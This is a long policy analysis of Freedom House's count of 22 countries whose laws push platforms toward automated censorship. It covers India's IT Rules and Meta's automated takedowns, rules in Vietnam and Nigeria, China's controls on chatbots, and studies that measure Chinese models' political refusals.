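# Kian Vesteinsson on governments using AI to automate online censorship

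## Who Vesteinsson is and how Freedom House counted 22 countries

Kian Vesteinsson researches internet freedom at Freedom House, a Washington nonprofit founded in 1941 that grades countries on how free their people are. Its flagship report, *Freedom in the World*, covers political rights and civil liberties. Vesteinsson works on an annual companion, *Freedom on the Net*, which scores countries on whether people can get online, what they can read and post there, and what happens to them afterwards. The main essay in the October 2023 edition was about artificial intelligence. It reported, in a finding that news outlets soon repeated, that laws in at least 22 countries required or pushed social media companies to use automated systems to take down political, social or religious speech.

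A government that wants a post removed can cut the internet connection, block the whole site or arrest the author. It can also leave the site up and require the company that runs it to delete the post, under threat of a fine or a block. Large platforms carry more posts than their staff could read, so software does much of the deleting. A law about removing posts therefore tends to become a law about software, even if it never mentions software. The 2023 finding was an attempt to count such laws.

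### The researcher and the report

Before joining Freedom House, Vesteinsson worked on police technology and surveillance for an association of American defence lawyers and later at Human Rights Watch, according to *Kian Vesteinsson*, a contributor biography on the law and policy site Just Security. The biography describes Vesteinsson as a senior research analyst for technology and democracy who led the work on *Freedom on the Net*. By 2026, the project's home page, Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net*, listed Vesteinsson as deputy director of research.

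Allie Funk, Adrian Shahbaz and Vesteinsson wrote the 2023 essay that included the count of 22. The count is a collective finding, since seven other staff members worked on that year's edition and the acknowledgements don't credit anyone in particular with the tally. Vesteinsson later wrote the 2025 edition with Grant Baker and *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (2026) alone.

That edition covered 70 countries, home to 88 percent of the world's internet users. Its coverage period, the twelve months it assessed, ran from June 2022 to May 2023. More than 85 analysts and advisers contributed. For each country, Freedom House invited at least one outside researcher or organisation to write a narrative report and propose scores on 21 indicators, guided by nearly 100 subquestions. The researchers then discussed the draft scores at regional meetings, and staff made a final review to keep scores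 roughly comparable across countries. Access to the internet accounts for up to 25 points, limits on content for up to 35 and violations of users' rights for up to 40. The total runs from 0, the least free, to 100. Iceland got 94 that year and China 9. The researchers for 19 countries, including China, India and Russia, asked to stay anonymous. This is a sensible precaution for people who live under the governments they grade, but it means readers can't judge their expertise.

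The number 22 comes from a separate exercise, not from these scores. Freedom House's *Acknowledgements* (2023) describes it briefly. Staff picked out several ways in which AI had worsened repression and gathered information on them across the 70 countries, partly from the outside researchers' reports and partly from their own research. One of the scoring subquestions does cover whether the state buys, or makes service providers buy, advanced technology to automate censorship. But it is one of five under a single six-point indicator on blocking and filtering, and the researchers award points only to the indicator, so a country's score doesn't show whether it is among the 22.

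### What the finding covers

Automated moderation is the use of software to find, remove or hide posts without a person deciding each case. The simplest kind, a keyword filter, catches any post that contains a word on its list. It is cheap to run, but people get round it with misspellings and invented slang. Matching software reduces a banned image or video to a short digital fingerprint and compares every new upload with the stored fingerprints, so it can stop further copies of the file but can't catch the first one. A classifier is a machine-learning model that learns from examples people have labelled as banned or allowed. It scores each new post, and the platform removes those that score above a threshold it has chosen. Lowering the threshold catches more banned posts but also more innocent ones. Classifiers are the best of these tools at catching new material in new words, though they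 also make mistakes. New America, an American think tank, argued in its *OSCE AI Free Expression Consultation Questions* that automated tools do badly where a decision needs context or subjective judgement.

Funk, Shahbaz and Vesteinsson (2023) stated the finding twice in their essay *The Repressive Power of Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote in the key findings that legal frameworks "mandate or incentivize digital platforms to deploy machine learning" against disfavoured political, social and religious speech, and in the censorship chapter that social media companies were required to use automated systems for content moderation, "either explicitly or indirectly through the imposition of tight deadlines" for removing banned material.

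Both versions include explicit mandates, which require platforms to use automated tools, and indirect mandates, which don't mention such tools but set removal deadlines so short that platforms have little choice but to use them. Unfortunately, Freedom House didn't say how many of the 22 fall into each group, which is probably the most useful thing a reader could know about the number. If nearly all were explicit, the count would show a striking legal trend, but if nearly all were indirect, it would mostly be a finding about deadlines.

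The two statements also differ in scope. One is about machine learning and the other is about automated systems, a wider term that includes keyword filters and file matching, neither of which requires machine learning. The key findings count laws aimed at disfavoured speech, whereas the chapter counts laws on banned material in general. The chapter then adds that "many countries" ban protected speech, meaning expression that international human rights law protects even where national law forbids it. Since "many" doesn't mean all, the chapter's 22, read strictly, could include a country whose law bans no protected speech.

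Later accounts left out most of this detail, starting with Freedom House's own. Its press release, *Advances in Artificial Intelligence Are Amplifying a Crisis for Human Rights Online* (2023), drops the words "or incentivize" and says only that the laws "mandate" machine learning. Its blog post, *Advances In AI are Compounding Internet Freedom's Decline* (2023), says platforms in 22 of the 70 countries "are required" to use automated systems. Journalists made similar changes. Woollacott's *Freedom On The Net Report Highlights Dangers Of AI* (2023) says the laws "require digital platforms to use machine learning". TIME (2023) went further and left automation out of the sentence, reporting that local laws in 22 countries require platforms to remove unacceptable content. That count would be much too low, because the same edition found governments forcing the removal of content in 45 countries.

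The web version of the essay gives 21 countries in its key findings and 22 in the chapter below. A repost of the key findings, beSpacific's *Highlights* (2023), also has 21, while the printable booklet, Freedom House's *The Repressive Power of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), has 22 in both places. Freedom House probably added a country late and didn't update the key findings on the web page. The booklet also gives 22 as the number of countries whose governments blocked social media or messaging platforms, but that count is unrelated. It covers one of nine "Key Internet Controls", and readers can check it against a printed grid showing which countries used each control.

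### Which countries, and by what rule

There is no such grid for the automation count. The authors discuss India, Vietnam and Nigeria as examples but do not name the other 19 countries as members of the group. Indonesia is a fair guess, since elsewhere in the chapter they describe an Indonesian regulation with tight deadlines and overly broad categories of prohibited speech.

A full list of the 22 countries probably exists. The acknowledgements in the 2023 edition refer readers to the project's website for the country data and sources behind the essay. The librarian Price (2021), in *Global Internet Freedom Declined for the 11th Consecutive Year*, listed a spreadsheet of data for the essays and graphics among the downloads for the 2021 edition. Freedom House now supplies its data on request. A list would show which countries were counted, but not necessarily why. Explaining that would require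 the coding rule that staff used to decide whether a deadline was tight, and neither the chapter nor the checklist of questions in the booklet gives a number of hours.

The examples include Nigeria's code of practice, which gives companies 48 hours, as a measure of the same type as the others. So if staff had a cut-off at all, it was presumably at least 48 hours.

The European Union, a group of democracies, has a regulation on terrorist content that took effect in June 2022 and gives a platform one hour to remove a post after a national authority orders it. That deadline easily passes the indirect test on speed. Five of the 70 countries were members of the Union: Estonia, France, Germany, Hungary and Italy. If staff tested only for speed, all five belong among the 22, leaving 17 places for the other countries. If staff left them out, they must have applied a further test of what the law bans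 and what safeguards surround it.

Such a test would be easy to defend. Freedom House's methodology accepts that states may restrict some speech if the restrictions are necessary, proportionate, transparent and open to appeal. An order against a terrorist recruitment video could meet that standard, unlike an order against a satirist. But then the number measures both the pressure to automate and the legitimacy of each country's speech law, which takes much more judgement to assess than finding a deadline in a law. The choice matters because the five countries make up nearly a quarter of the total. The chapter does not mention the European rule.

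A more basic problem with treating deadlines as mandates is that, in many such laws, the clock starts when an official notifies the company about a particular post. The official has already found the post, so an employee only has to review and delete it. A platform that gets ten notices a week can do this by hand within 48 hours, perhaps even within one, but a platform that gets ten thousand cannot. A company that fears the penalty for a missed notice may also start screening posts in advance so that officials find less to complain about, and in that case a short deadline does lead to classifiers. Whether this happens in a given country depends on how many notices arrive and how much a late response harms the company. Funk and colleagues argue that deadlines have this effect in Vietnam, where the ministry can block a platform that fails to comply, and their argument is persuasive there. For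 Nigeria, they concede that the extent of enforcement since the change of president in 2023 is unclear.

The true number of such laws may well be higher, since Freedom House counted "at least 22" and most of the world's countries lie outside the 70 it covered. But 22 out of 70 does not mean that about a third of all governments have such laws, because Freedom House chose the countries to illustrate a variety of political systems.

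### Why there is no newer figure

The obvious remedy would be to count again using a published rule, but Freedom House is less able to do that than it was in 2023. In 2025 the United States government dismantled its foreign aid institutions and ended its support for internet freedom programmes. Freedom House's *An Uncertain Future for the Global Internet* (2025) lists *Freedom on the Net* among the projects that lost their funding. Foundations and individual donors kept the report running. Vesteinsson told Tech Policy Press, for *Global Internet Freedom Declines for 15th Consecutive Year* (2025), that the organisation had to end its long-standing contracts with researchers and redesign the project.

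The redesign matters for this count because the 2023 tally drew partly on full narratives written by outside authors. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net Research Methodology* explains that for the 2025 edition, staff took over the research on all 72 countries, consulted independent experts on the scores for a majority of them, and wrote summaries of key developments in place of the narratives. The standing list of tracked restrictions also shrank, from nine in 2023 to six in Freedom House's *Key Internet Controls 2025* (2025).

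In 2026, Freedom House paused work on 34 countries and assessed 38. Vesteinsson's 2026 essay is mainly about internet shutdowns, age checks on social media and narrowly drawn laws on AI-generated content, and it does not repeat or revise the count. The key findings of the 2025 edition do not update it either. The count of 22 therefore describes the law as of May 2023, before most of the regulation that people now argue about. A new count across the 38 countries would not be comparable, since the total could fall just because some of the original 22 were no longer in the survey.

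### The critics of Freedom House

Political scientists have objected to Freedom House's expert scoring for decades, mostly to the scores in *Freedom in the World*. In *Conceptualizing and Measuring Democracy* (2002), Gerardo Munck and Jay Verkuilen complained that outsiders could not trace how the evidence led to the score. Nils Steiner later compared the ratings with those of other democracy indices and found that Freedom House tended to give higher ratings to countries on good terms with the United States, most clearly during the Cold War.

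The second complaint stems from suspicion about Freedom House's funding. The American government's share had reached 86 percent by 2016, according to Wikipedia's *Freedom House*. Donors to the 2023 edition included the State Department, the Dutch foreign ministry, Amazon, Google and Verizon. Google owns YouTube, and the report describes how governments treat that platform. Freedom House replies that it is committed to editorial independence and that donors have no influence over its research priorities, findings or recommendations. In defence of its scoring, it points to its published questions, review meetings and a final check by staff for consistency between countries.

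The 2023 edition gives that reply some support, because its treatment of the United States does not look like the result of crude interference by the funder. Freedom House had State Department funding when it wrote that a national ban on TikTok would undermine the free speech of millions of Americans, and it scored the United States at 76, below Costa Rica and Taiwan.

The complaint about retracing Freedom House's steps is harder to answer, at least for the count of 22 countries. Anyone can read an explicit mandate in the statute, whoever paid for the research. But to count an indirect mandate, someone has to judge that a deadline is too short and the banned speech too broad, and even an unbiased researcher could be gentler with Germany than with Vietnam, for reasons good or bad. Freedom House could answer most of this complaint by publishing the rule it used and marking whether each country's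 mandate is explicit or indirect.

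## What the laws of India, Vietnam and Nigeria require of platforms

Funk, Shahbaz and Vesteinsson name only three of their 22 countries as examples, but their description of those three can be compared with the law. India's rules mention automated tools, while the rules in Vietnam and Nigeria, by their account, only set deadlines. India has rewritten its rules since 2023, and there is now some evidence of what happens when a government makes automated removal compulsory.

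### India's clause on automated tools

The Government of India's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021* set out what an online company must do to keep its safe harbour, the legal protection from liability for what its users post. Rule 3(1)(d) gave platforms 36 hours to take down a post after a court order or government notice. Rule 4(4), the clause on automation, applies only to large platforms. It covers depictions of rape and child sexual abuse, and anything "exactly identical in content" to material the platform has already removed under rule 3(1)(d).

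Until February 2026, a large platform had only to "endeavour to deploy" technology to find such material, and PRS Legislative Research's *Rules and Regulations Review* uses the same verb in its summary of the clause. A platform that had tried and failed could therefore argue that it had complied. The clause also required the measures to be proportionate to users' interests in free speech and privacy, and required platforms to provide human oversight and review the tools periodically for accuracy, fairness and bias.

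Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2023* (2023) describes a stronger duty, saying that the Rules require large platforms to use AI-based moderation tools for broad types of content, such as speech that could undermine public order, decency or morality, as well as for content that officials had already ordered removed. But rule 4(4) only required platforms to try, and apart from sexual abuse content, it covered only copies of material already ordered removed. It did not require them to search for indecent or unpatriotic speech. Terms like "public order" matter earlier, when an official decides what to order removed. Finding exact copies also takes only matching software, not machine learning.

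Still, even a soft duty has some force when safe harbour depends on it, and a cautious company lawyer would probably have advised building the tool. It is reasonable to count India among the countries whose laws "mandate or incentivize" automation, though in 2023 its law only incentivized it.

### The BBC documentary

The main example is an order from early 2023, when the Indian authorities told YouTube and Twitter to restrict access within India to a BBC documentary about communal violence in Gujarat during Narendra Modi's time as the state's chief minister. Freedom House (2023) says the platforms "were required" under the Rules to then scan for any further posts that shared the film. Funk went further in an interview with TIME, saying that the platforms now had to remove every post that mentioned the documentary, without any new order. She called this "censorship in perpetuity".

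Whether rule 4(4) applied depends on which power the government used. Section 69A of India's Information Technology Act allows the government to block content on narrow grounds such as sovereignty and public order. *India’s Opposition Party Takes Meta’s Automated Takedowns to Court* (Sinha, 2026) explains that the Supreme Court upheld the section in 2015 because it also required written orders with reasons and a chance for the affected speakers to be heard. A notice under rule 3(1)(d) is a separate route with fewer safeguards, and rule 4(4) covers only copies of content that platforms remove after such a notice.

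Freedom House does not say which legal power was used to issue the BBC order. An adviser to the information ministry said at the time that the ministry had used its emergency powers, which rest on the grounds in section 69A. If so, the order probably fell outside rule 4(4), although a government lawyer could argue that a blocking order also serves as a notice under rule 3(1)(d).

Even if that reply is right, the platforms would only have had to look for exact copies, such as a fresh upload of the whole film. That would exclude posts that merely mentioned the film, and probably short clips with commentary. The clause therefore doesn't support Funk's statement to TIME, and the version in the report is doubtful. The order may have told the platforms to watch for new uploads, but then the duty came from the order and not from a standing rule on automation.

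### The amendments of February 2026

Amendments to India's rules in 2026 made the 2023 description much more accurate. The amendments, dated 10 February and in force since 20 February, cut the deadline for official removal orders from 36 hours to three, and for complaints about nudity and sexual images from 24 hours to two (Gazette of India, 2026). The ministry also removed "endeavour to" from rule 4(4), so large platforms must now "deploy appropriate technical measures, including automated tools or other suitable mechanisms". The conditions on proportionality and human oversight remain.

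The clause requires platforms to identify copies and to show a notice to anyone who tries to open one. It does not use the word "remove" for this duty, but a platform that identified a copy of an unlawful post and left it up would risk losing its safe harbour.

Under another new provision, a platform does not lose its safe harbour by taking down material in compliance with the Rules, including when automated tools detected the violation. It probably also keeps that protection if it removes a lawful post by mistake, but it can lose it by leaving up a banned copy. A company that cares mainly about its legal exposure would therefore set its system to remove too much.

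The duties on AI-generated content extend beyond copies of known material. They apply to audio and images that a computer has created or altered to look real, which the Rules call "synthetically generated information". Any service that lets people make or share this material must use technical measures to stop them from posting anything unlawful, including "vulgar" or "indecent" material and deceptive depictions of a real person or event. It must label the rest. Large platforms must also ask users, before publication, whether an upload is synthetic, and use technical means to check the answer. The exemptions cover routine editing, illustrative material in documents and accessibility tools, but not satire. Matching software can't catch new material, so this part of the Rules pushes platforms towards classifiers. It comes closer than rule 4(4) to what the authors described in 2023, though only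 for synthetic material.

The electronics and information technology ministry (MeitY) gave its reasons in a set of questions and answers, *IT Act & Rules* (2026). It cited fraud using faked voices and faces, intimate images that AI produces without the subject's consent, child abuse material, and misinformation that threatens public order. These harms are serious, and a two-hour limit for intimate images is easy to defend. But the reasons all concern synthetic content, while the three-hour deadline and the copy clause apply to every kind of post. The ministry says little about the copy clause except that the duty is now clearer, mandatory and proportionate.

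Companies had little chance to object to the shorter deadline because the ministry had left it out of the draft it released in October 2025, according to Telecom Live's *Social media firms must remove ‘unlawful, hurtful’ content within three hours*. Reuters' *India tightens grip on social media with new three-hour takedown rule* (2026) predicted that Meta, YouTube and X would find it challenging to comply. Digital Rights Monitor's *India’s AI rules set three-hour deadline for content takedown* (2026) reported a technology lawyer's view that meeting the deadline was practically impossible.

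Civil society groups worry more about who sends the orders. Since 2023, state and federal agencies, including the police, have been able to send removal notices for content that is unlawful under any Indian law. Since 2024 they have sent them through a government website, Sahyog. The government amended rule 3(1)(d) again in October 2025. MeitY's *Government notifies amendments to Rule 3(1)(d) of the IT Rules, 2021* (2025) says the change is meant to "enhance transparency, accountability and safeguards", while Human Rights Watch (2026) says it formalises a portal with little transparency and even fewer safeguards. Both accounts are partly right. A police notice must now come from an officer of at least the rank of Deputy Inspector General, which is a real limit, but the person who wrote the post still gets no hearing.

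The gazette shows that India's three-hour takedown limit has been law since February 2026, but in August *Govt proposes three-hour deadline for takedown of unlawful AI content* (The New Indian Express, 2026) described it as a draft proposal. Pandey (2026), in *India Cuts Social Media Content Removal Deadline*, and Business Today (2026) reported it as already adopted. A separate draft that spring, on which MeitY (2026) invited comments until 14 April, dealt with platforms' compliance with the ministry's advisories and with oversight of digital media.

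### What Meta removed, and the court cases

Meta publishes a count of the items it hides in a country because of local law. *Blocked, never told why* (Surya and Usmani) reports that Meta restricted 28,000 items in India in the first half of 2025. *What is Modi's automated takedown law* (Vengattil and Kalra, 2026) puts the count at 41,357 in the second half of that year and 5.44 million in the first half of 2026. Meta attributes the jump to automated detection of "100% identical copies", not to a rise in legal requests. The government's figures fit that explanation, since agencies sent platforms about 298,000 links between March and July, far too few to account for Meta's 5.44 million restrictions.

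The earlier counts suggest that Meta did little automatic copying while the rule only required it to "endeavour". This is another reason to doubt that the old wording led to searches for the BBC film, though YouTube and Twitter may have behaved differently.

*Meta Streamlines State Censorship in India with Automated Takedowns* (Iyer, 2026) describes Meta as restricting content without government orders. Meta does restrict each copy without a separate order, but under rule 4(4) the sweep has to start from a post the platform removed after an order or notice. Whether Meta's system restricts only copies is now in dispute. The youth wing of the opposition Congress party sued Meta and the government on 25 November, asking the Delhi High Court to strike down the rule. Its petition lists posts that Meta made unavailable in India, including a birthday greeting, a wedding invitation and a tribute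 to the father of the party leader Rahul Gandhi. According to the petition, all they have in common is Gandhi's name or photograph. Sinha adds cases from outside the party, including a political cartoonist whose Instagram account was restricted for weeks.

One possible explanation is that "exactly identical in content" does not specify whether the whole post has to match or only a picture in it. If the software compares pictures, an order against one post with a common press photograph of Gandhi would also hide birthday greetings that use the same photograph. That would produce much of the pattern in the petition even if the software had no political bias. This is a guess, and it would not explain matches on a name alone. Meta calls the system an "unprecedented" technical effort that it is still refining.

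The courts have not yet settled these disputes. Benwal (2026) reported in *Bombay High Court Adjourns Sine Die Petition Filed By Kunal Kamra* that the court adjourned challenges to the Sahyog portal by the comedian Kunal Kamra and the lawyer Haresh Jagtiani on 11 September without setting a new date. X is also still challenging the portal in court. The legal news site LiveLaw (2026) filed its own petition against mandatory automated blocking after Instagram hid two of its videos about Supreme Court proceedings, and the Delhi High Court issued notice on it on 19 November. Meta opposed the Congress petition on 3 December, and the court adjourned it until 18 January.

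India's rule 4(4), as it read in February, made clear what a large platform had to do and what it risked by refusing, but no one could have predicted from the text that Meta's restrictions would grow 130-fold, or what other companies would do. Google received formal requests covering more than 65,000 items in India in the same six months, its highest total ever, but it gives no details of any automated tools, and X does not disclose its latest figures. A large total also does not show what kind of speech was restricted. Meta restricted 20.6 million items in Indonesia in the same period, and says it restricted over 20 million of them for alleged breaches of gambling laws.

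### Vietnam and Nigeria

Vietnam's law puts heavy pressure on platforms without mentioning software. Under regulations from August 2022, platforms must remove "toxic" content within one day of an official notice, and the Ministry of Public Security can block any that fail to comply. Freedom House argues that this encourages companies to remove too much, at a pace that only automation allows. The threat of losing access to the whole country and the vagueness of "toxic" probably add more to that pressure than the one-day limit does. A further decree that took effect in December 2024 kept the limit.

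Vesteinsson and his co-authors also report that Vietnamese officials later demanded that companies use AI to remove toxic content. This demand is better evidence of intent than the deadline, but it isn't part of a law, which matters when counting legal frameworks. It also suggests that a survey of statutes will miss some of the pressure on companies in countries where officials can simply ask.

Meta's *Content Restrictions Case studies* describes a case from August 2026 in which the same ministry demanded that the company adjust the algorithms of Threads, its text-based social network, to limit the spread of posts about a 2025 traffic incident. Refusal could have led to restrictions on access to Threads in Vietnam. Meta found that the content broke none of its rules but restricted specific topics anyway. The removal deadline hardly mattered here because the ministry wanted a change to the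 ranking software.

Nigeria is the weakest of the three examples. Its code of practice, from October 2022, gives companies 48 hours to remove content after a notice from a government agency. Freedom House identifies no clause about automated tools and no penalty, and it acknowledges that Nigeria censors far less than India or Vietnam. Companies did know that the government was willing to block a platform, because President Muhammadu Buhari had earlier blocked Twitter for seven months after it deleted a post in which he appeared to threaten separatists with violence. But Freedom House could not tell how far the government had enforced the code since Bola Tinubu's election in February 2023. Without evidence of many notices or of punishment for late replies, the code gives platforms a reason to answer official notices promptly but little reason to automate.

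### The authors' remedies

Freedom House does not want platforms to give up automated moderation, which it considers useful for finding influence operations and for sparing human moderators the worst images. It wants laws on online content to require audits and greater transparency about algorithms, and to give users notice, an explanation, and a way to appeal. It also wants platforms to keep safe harbour for most of what users post, and courts to decide what is illegal. It says companies should provide an opportunity for meaningful human review when they automate removals, and should challenge excessive government demands in court. It considers parts of the European Union's Digital Services Act a promising model.

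Indian law already requires some of this. Large platforms must publish monthly reports that include the number of links they removed through automated monitoring, and must review their tools for bias. The widest gap is in notice and appeal. The IT Rules require a large platform to warn users and hear their objections when it removes a post "on its own accord" under rule 3(1)(b), its general content standards. This protection doesn't seem to cover a person whose post the software has matched to an earlier one, because the platform is acting under rule 4(4). No official has written an order about that person's post either. According to Alt News (2026), the notice on such posts refers only to Meta's automated systems and the IT Rules. In most countries, Meta tells users which authority asked for a restriction, but Meta's *Content Restrictions Based on Local Law* lists India among the exceptions,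 citing mainly legal obligations and regulatory considerations. Users who can't find out which order led to the removal will struggle to challenge it.

Audits would help less than the paper suggests. An audit could catch software that hides wedding invitations by mistake, but a system that applied an unlawful order without error to ten thousand posts would pass any accuracy test. The proposal to leave questions of legality to the courts matters much more for those posts.

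Freedom House recommends safe harbour protections for platforms, covering both content they leave up and content they remove in good faith. India's 2026 amendments strengthened the protection for removals, but the protection for content left up still depends on obeying orders within three hours. A government could therefore adopt only the part of the recommendation that covers removals and end up with more automated censorship.

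## How China controls chatbots, and what tests of their answers show

The Indian, Vietnamese and Nigerian rules cover posts written by people. A chatbot writes its own text, so a government that wants to control it has to target the model or the company that runs it. ChatGPT was less than a year old when Funk, Shahbaz and Vesteinsson published their 2023 essay, and they thought chatbots could weaken or strengthen authoritarian censorship.

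ChatGPT and Google's Bard were trained on text from across the global internet, including material that authoritarian states suppress. A person who could not open a foreign news site might still learn what was on it by asking a chatbot. Freedom House likened this to the early promise of news websites and social media, though governments later learned to control both. But if a state decides what a chatbot learns and what it may say, the chatbot will repeat the official version to anyone who asks. Freedom House warned that such tools "could serve as force multipliers for censorship" and expected more governments to write rules for them.

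### China's rules in 2023

China acted early against foreign chatbots. In February 2023, regulators ordered the technology companies Tencent and Ant Group to keep ChatGPT off their services, including third-party apps they carried. Apple removed more than 100 similar apps from its Chinese app store to comply with local rules. In Vietnam, officials warned citizens against ChatGPT, which they accused of smearing the state and the ruling Communist Party.

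China's government regulates chatbots through the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), describe the measures as an extension of the system China already used for social media. Companies do the censoring, and the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), can fine them or shut them down.

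Article 4 requires chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". It bans content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system and content that harms the nation's image, which true statements can easily do. Developers must ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data, and Freedom House points out that the Party defines those words. Any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before public release. The CAC approved 41 suppliers in June 2023, and companies released five chatbots that August.

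Freedom House had only limited evidence of how these controls affected chatbots' answers. It reported that Baidu's ERNIE Bot had refused to discuss Tiananmen Square, where the army killed thousands of people during pro-democracy protests in 1989, and that Chinese chatbots had repeated Party claims about Taiwan. These are good examples, but a few conversations can't show how often a chatbot refuses or whether the rules are the reason.

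### The security standard of 2025

The Measures remain in force, and by November 2025 the register had grown to 611 services and 306 apps, according to *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*, a report by the Central European think tank CEIAS. Regulators also check on companies after their services launch. Pan and Xu quote the CAC's account of a 2025 campaign in which the developer Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources and two other companies improved their software for blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content.

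China has also added rules for AI companions, which took effect on 15 July 2026, Science and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026) reported. The rules impose further content requirements and safety assessments, but only on services that offer continuing emotional interaction, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

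China's most detailed account of what a chatbot company has to do is in a national standard, GB/T 45654, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), lists 31 risks. The first are violations of "socialist core values", which include harming the national image and undermining social stability. Many of the others would be familiar anywhere, such as discrimination, breaches of privacy and disclosure of trade secrets.

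Before a company collects text from a source, it must check a sample, and it can't use the source if more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It must check again after collection and filter everything it keeps. If it uses foreign data, it must combine it with domestic data in a reasonable proportion. A companion standard covers training data in more detail. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated a draft of it as *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, with a note explaining that "safety" there includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule.

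The company must also test a sample of the model's answers, and at least 90 percent must be free of all 31 risks. An appendix suggests using at least 2,000 questions about the risks, 500 that the model should refuse, and 500 that it should answer. Companies should update the questions every month. To pass, the model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer.

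The questions that a model should answer cover China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. A company therefore can't pass by blocking everything that touches on Chinese politics. Its chatbot has to refuse some questions, but it also has to discuss the political system in ways the rules allow.

The 90 percent requirement applies to the model's direct output, before any other processing. Read literally, this means a company can't take an uncensored model and rely on a filter to catch the forbidden answers. The model itself has to comply, so anyone who copies it also copies whatever censorship it has learned. Companies must also screen what users type, using keywords and classifiers, and warn users that they will suspend service to anyone who repeatedly enters banned material.

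It is uncertain how strictly all this applies. The standard is recommended rather than compulsory, as the "T" in its number indicates, and the refusal thresholds appear only in its appendix. Its translators are unsure whether officials can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely. But the standard supports the registration process, so a company that wants to launch a chatbot has a strong reason to meet it. DeepSeek, Baidu and Alibaba's cloud company helped to draft it.

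### Where control enters a model

Companies first train a language model to predict text from a large collection of documents. If the collection leaves out a protest, the model's answers will contain little about it, and if the collection is full of state media, the answers will tend to repeat them. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it, including at foreign companies, because Chinese government positions appear in widely used training data. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reported that researchers got more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English from two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus.

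Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on examples of the answers they want. This can teach it to refuse questions it could otherwise answer. Filters are separate programs that block a question before the model processes it, or an answer before the user sees it. ERNIE Bot, for example, responded to some of Pan and Xu's questions by suggesting a change of topic, and the earlier conversation then disappeared from the chat history.

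Researchers can tell fairly well whether a refusal comes from a filter or from training when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone can then run the model on their own computer without the company's filters, so any refusal that remains comes from training. Researchers can also recognize some filters because they return an error code where a fine-tuned model would write a polite sentence.

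The effects of training data and fine-tuning are much harder to separate, because both shape the weights. One clue is whether the same model answers more freely in English, as it should if gaps in Chinese-language data cause the refusals. Researchers can also ask a model to sort the requests it refuses, to see whether it understands them. To be certain, they would probably need the developer's training records.

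### Pan and Xu's 145 questions

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese models were Baichuan, ChatGLM and ERNIE Bot from 2023 and DeepSeek from 2025. The American models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and two versions of Meta's Llama 2. The questions covered events that censors had removed from Chinese social media, events in Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. Pan and Xu chose the questions in June 2023, before the Measures took effect. They asked eight of the models each question 100 times in Chinese and 100 times in English. They ran fewer conversations with ERNIE Bot, all in Chinese.

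In Chinese, Baichuan refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 percent, ERNIE Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No American model refused more than 2.8 percent of the time. CEIAS gives the Chinese range as 30 to 60 percent, which leaves out ChatGLM.

Some of the answers were also completely wrong. The error rate ranged from about 8 percent for Baichuan and ChatGLM to about 22 percent for DeepSeek, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the GPT models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. A reply about internet censorship left out the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites, and said that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law.

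These results support the hopeful part of the 2023 argument. The American models answered nearly every question in Chinese, including questions about people whom China's censors have tried to erase. But people in China need access to those models, and China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023.

It is harder to establish whether China's rules cause the refusals. Chinese companies might have weaker technology, or customers who want different things. To test this, Pan and Xu looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions and found a much smaller gap between Chinese and American models. A general weakness would have shown up on those questions too. They also found that the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, as one would expect if censored training data contributed to the refusals, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models.

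Among the Chinese models, ChatGLM refused least often and was the only one tested in a version from before the Measures took effect. That fits the idea that the rules increase refusals, but ChatGLM is a single model, and its academic origins could explain the difference just as well.

Part of the gap may be due to ignorance. Censors have already removed most of the banned topics from the Chinese internet, so comparison with less sensitive questions can't show whether a model was instructed to stay silent or lacked material. Pan and Xu's list of phrases that signal a refusal also includes "I do not know". *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), a study of questions about political figures, had the same problem. Chinese models refused more often about Chinese figures than about others, but some apparent refusals came from models that said they did not know the person. Ignorance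 probably explains only a small part of Pan and Xu's result, since the Chinese models also refused far more than the American ones in English, where information about these topics is easy to find. Still, Pan and Xu say that their study does not establish a causal link.

### The same request in different countries

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, avoided much of this problem by changing only the place names and the word for the government between versions of a request. They wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and set each one in China, in a foreign democracy and in a fictional place. They also used newer models, in three groups: American models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash), Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6), and two small models with published weights, one from each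 country. The table shows the share of English requests each group refused.

| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Kimi, for example, gave a detailed plan for a lawful petition in a Canadian city. When the request named Chinese cities, it declined and pointed the user to official channels. Its first answer shows that it could plan a petition, so a lack of information can't explain the refusal.

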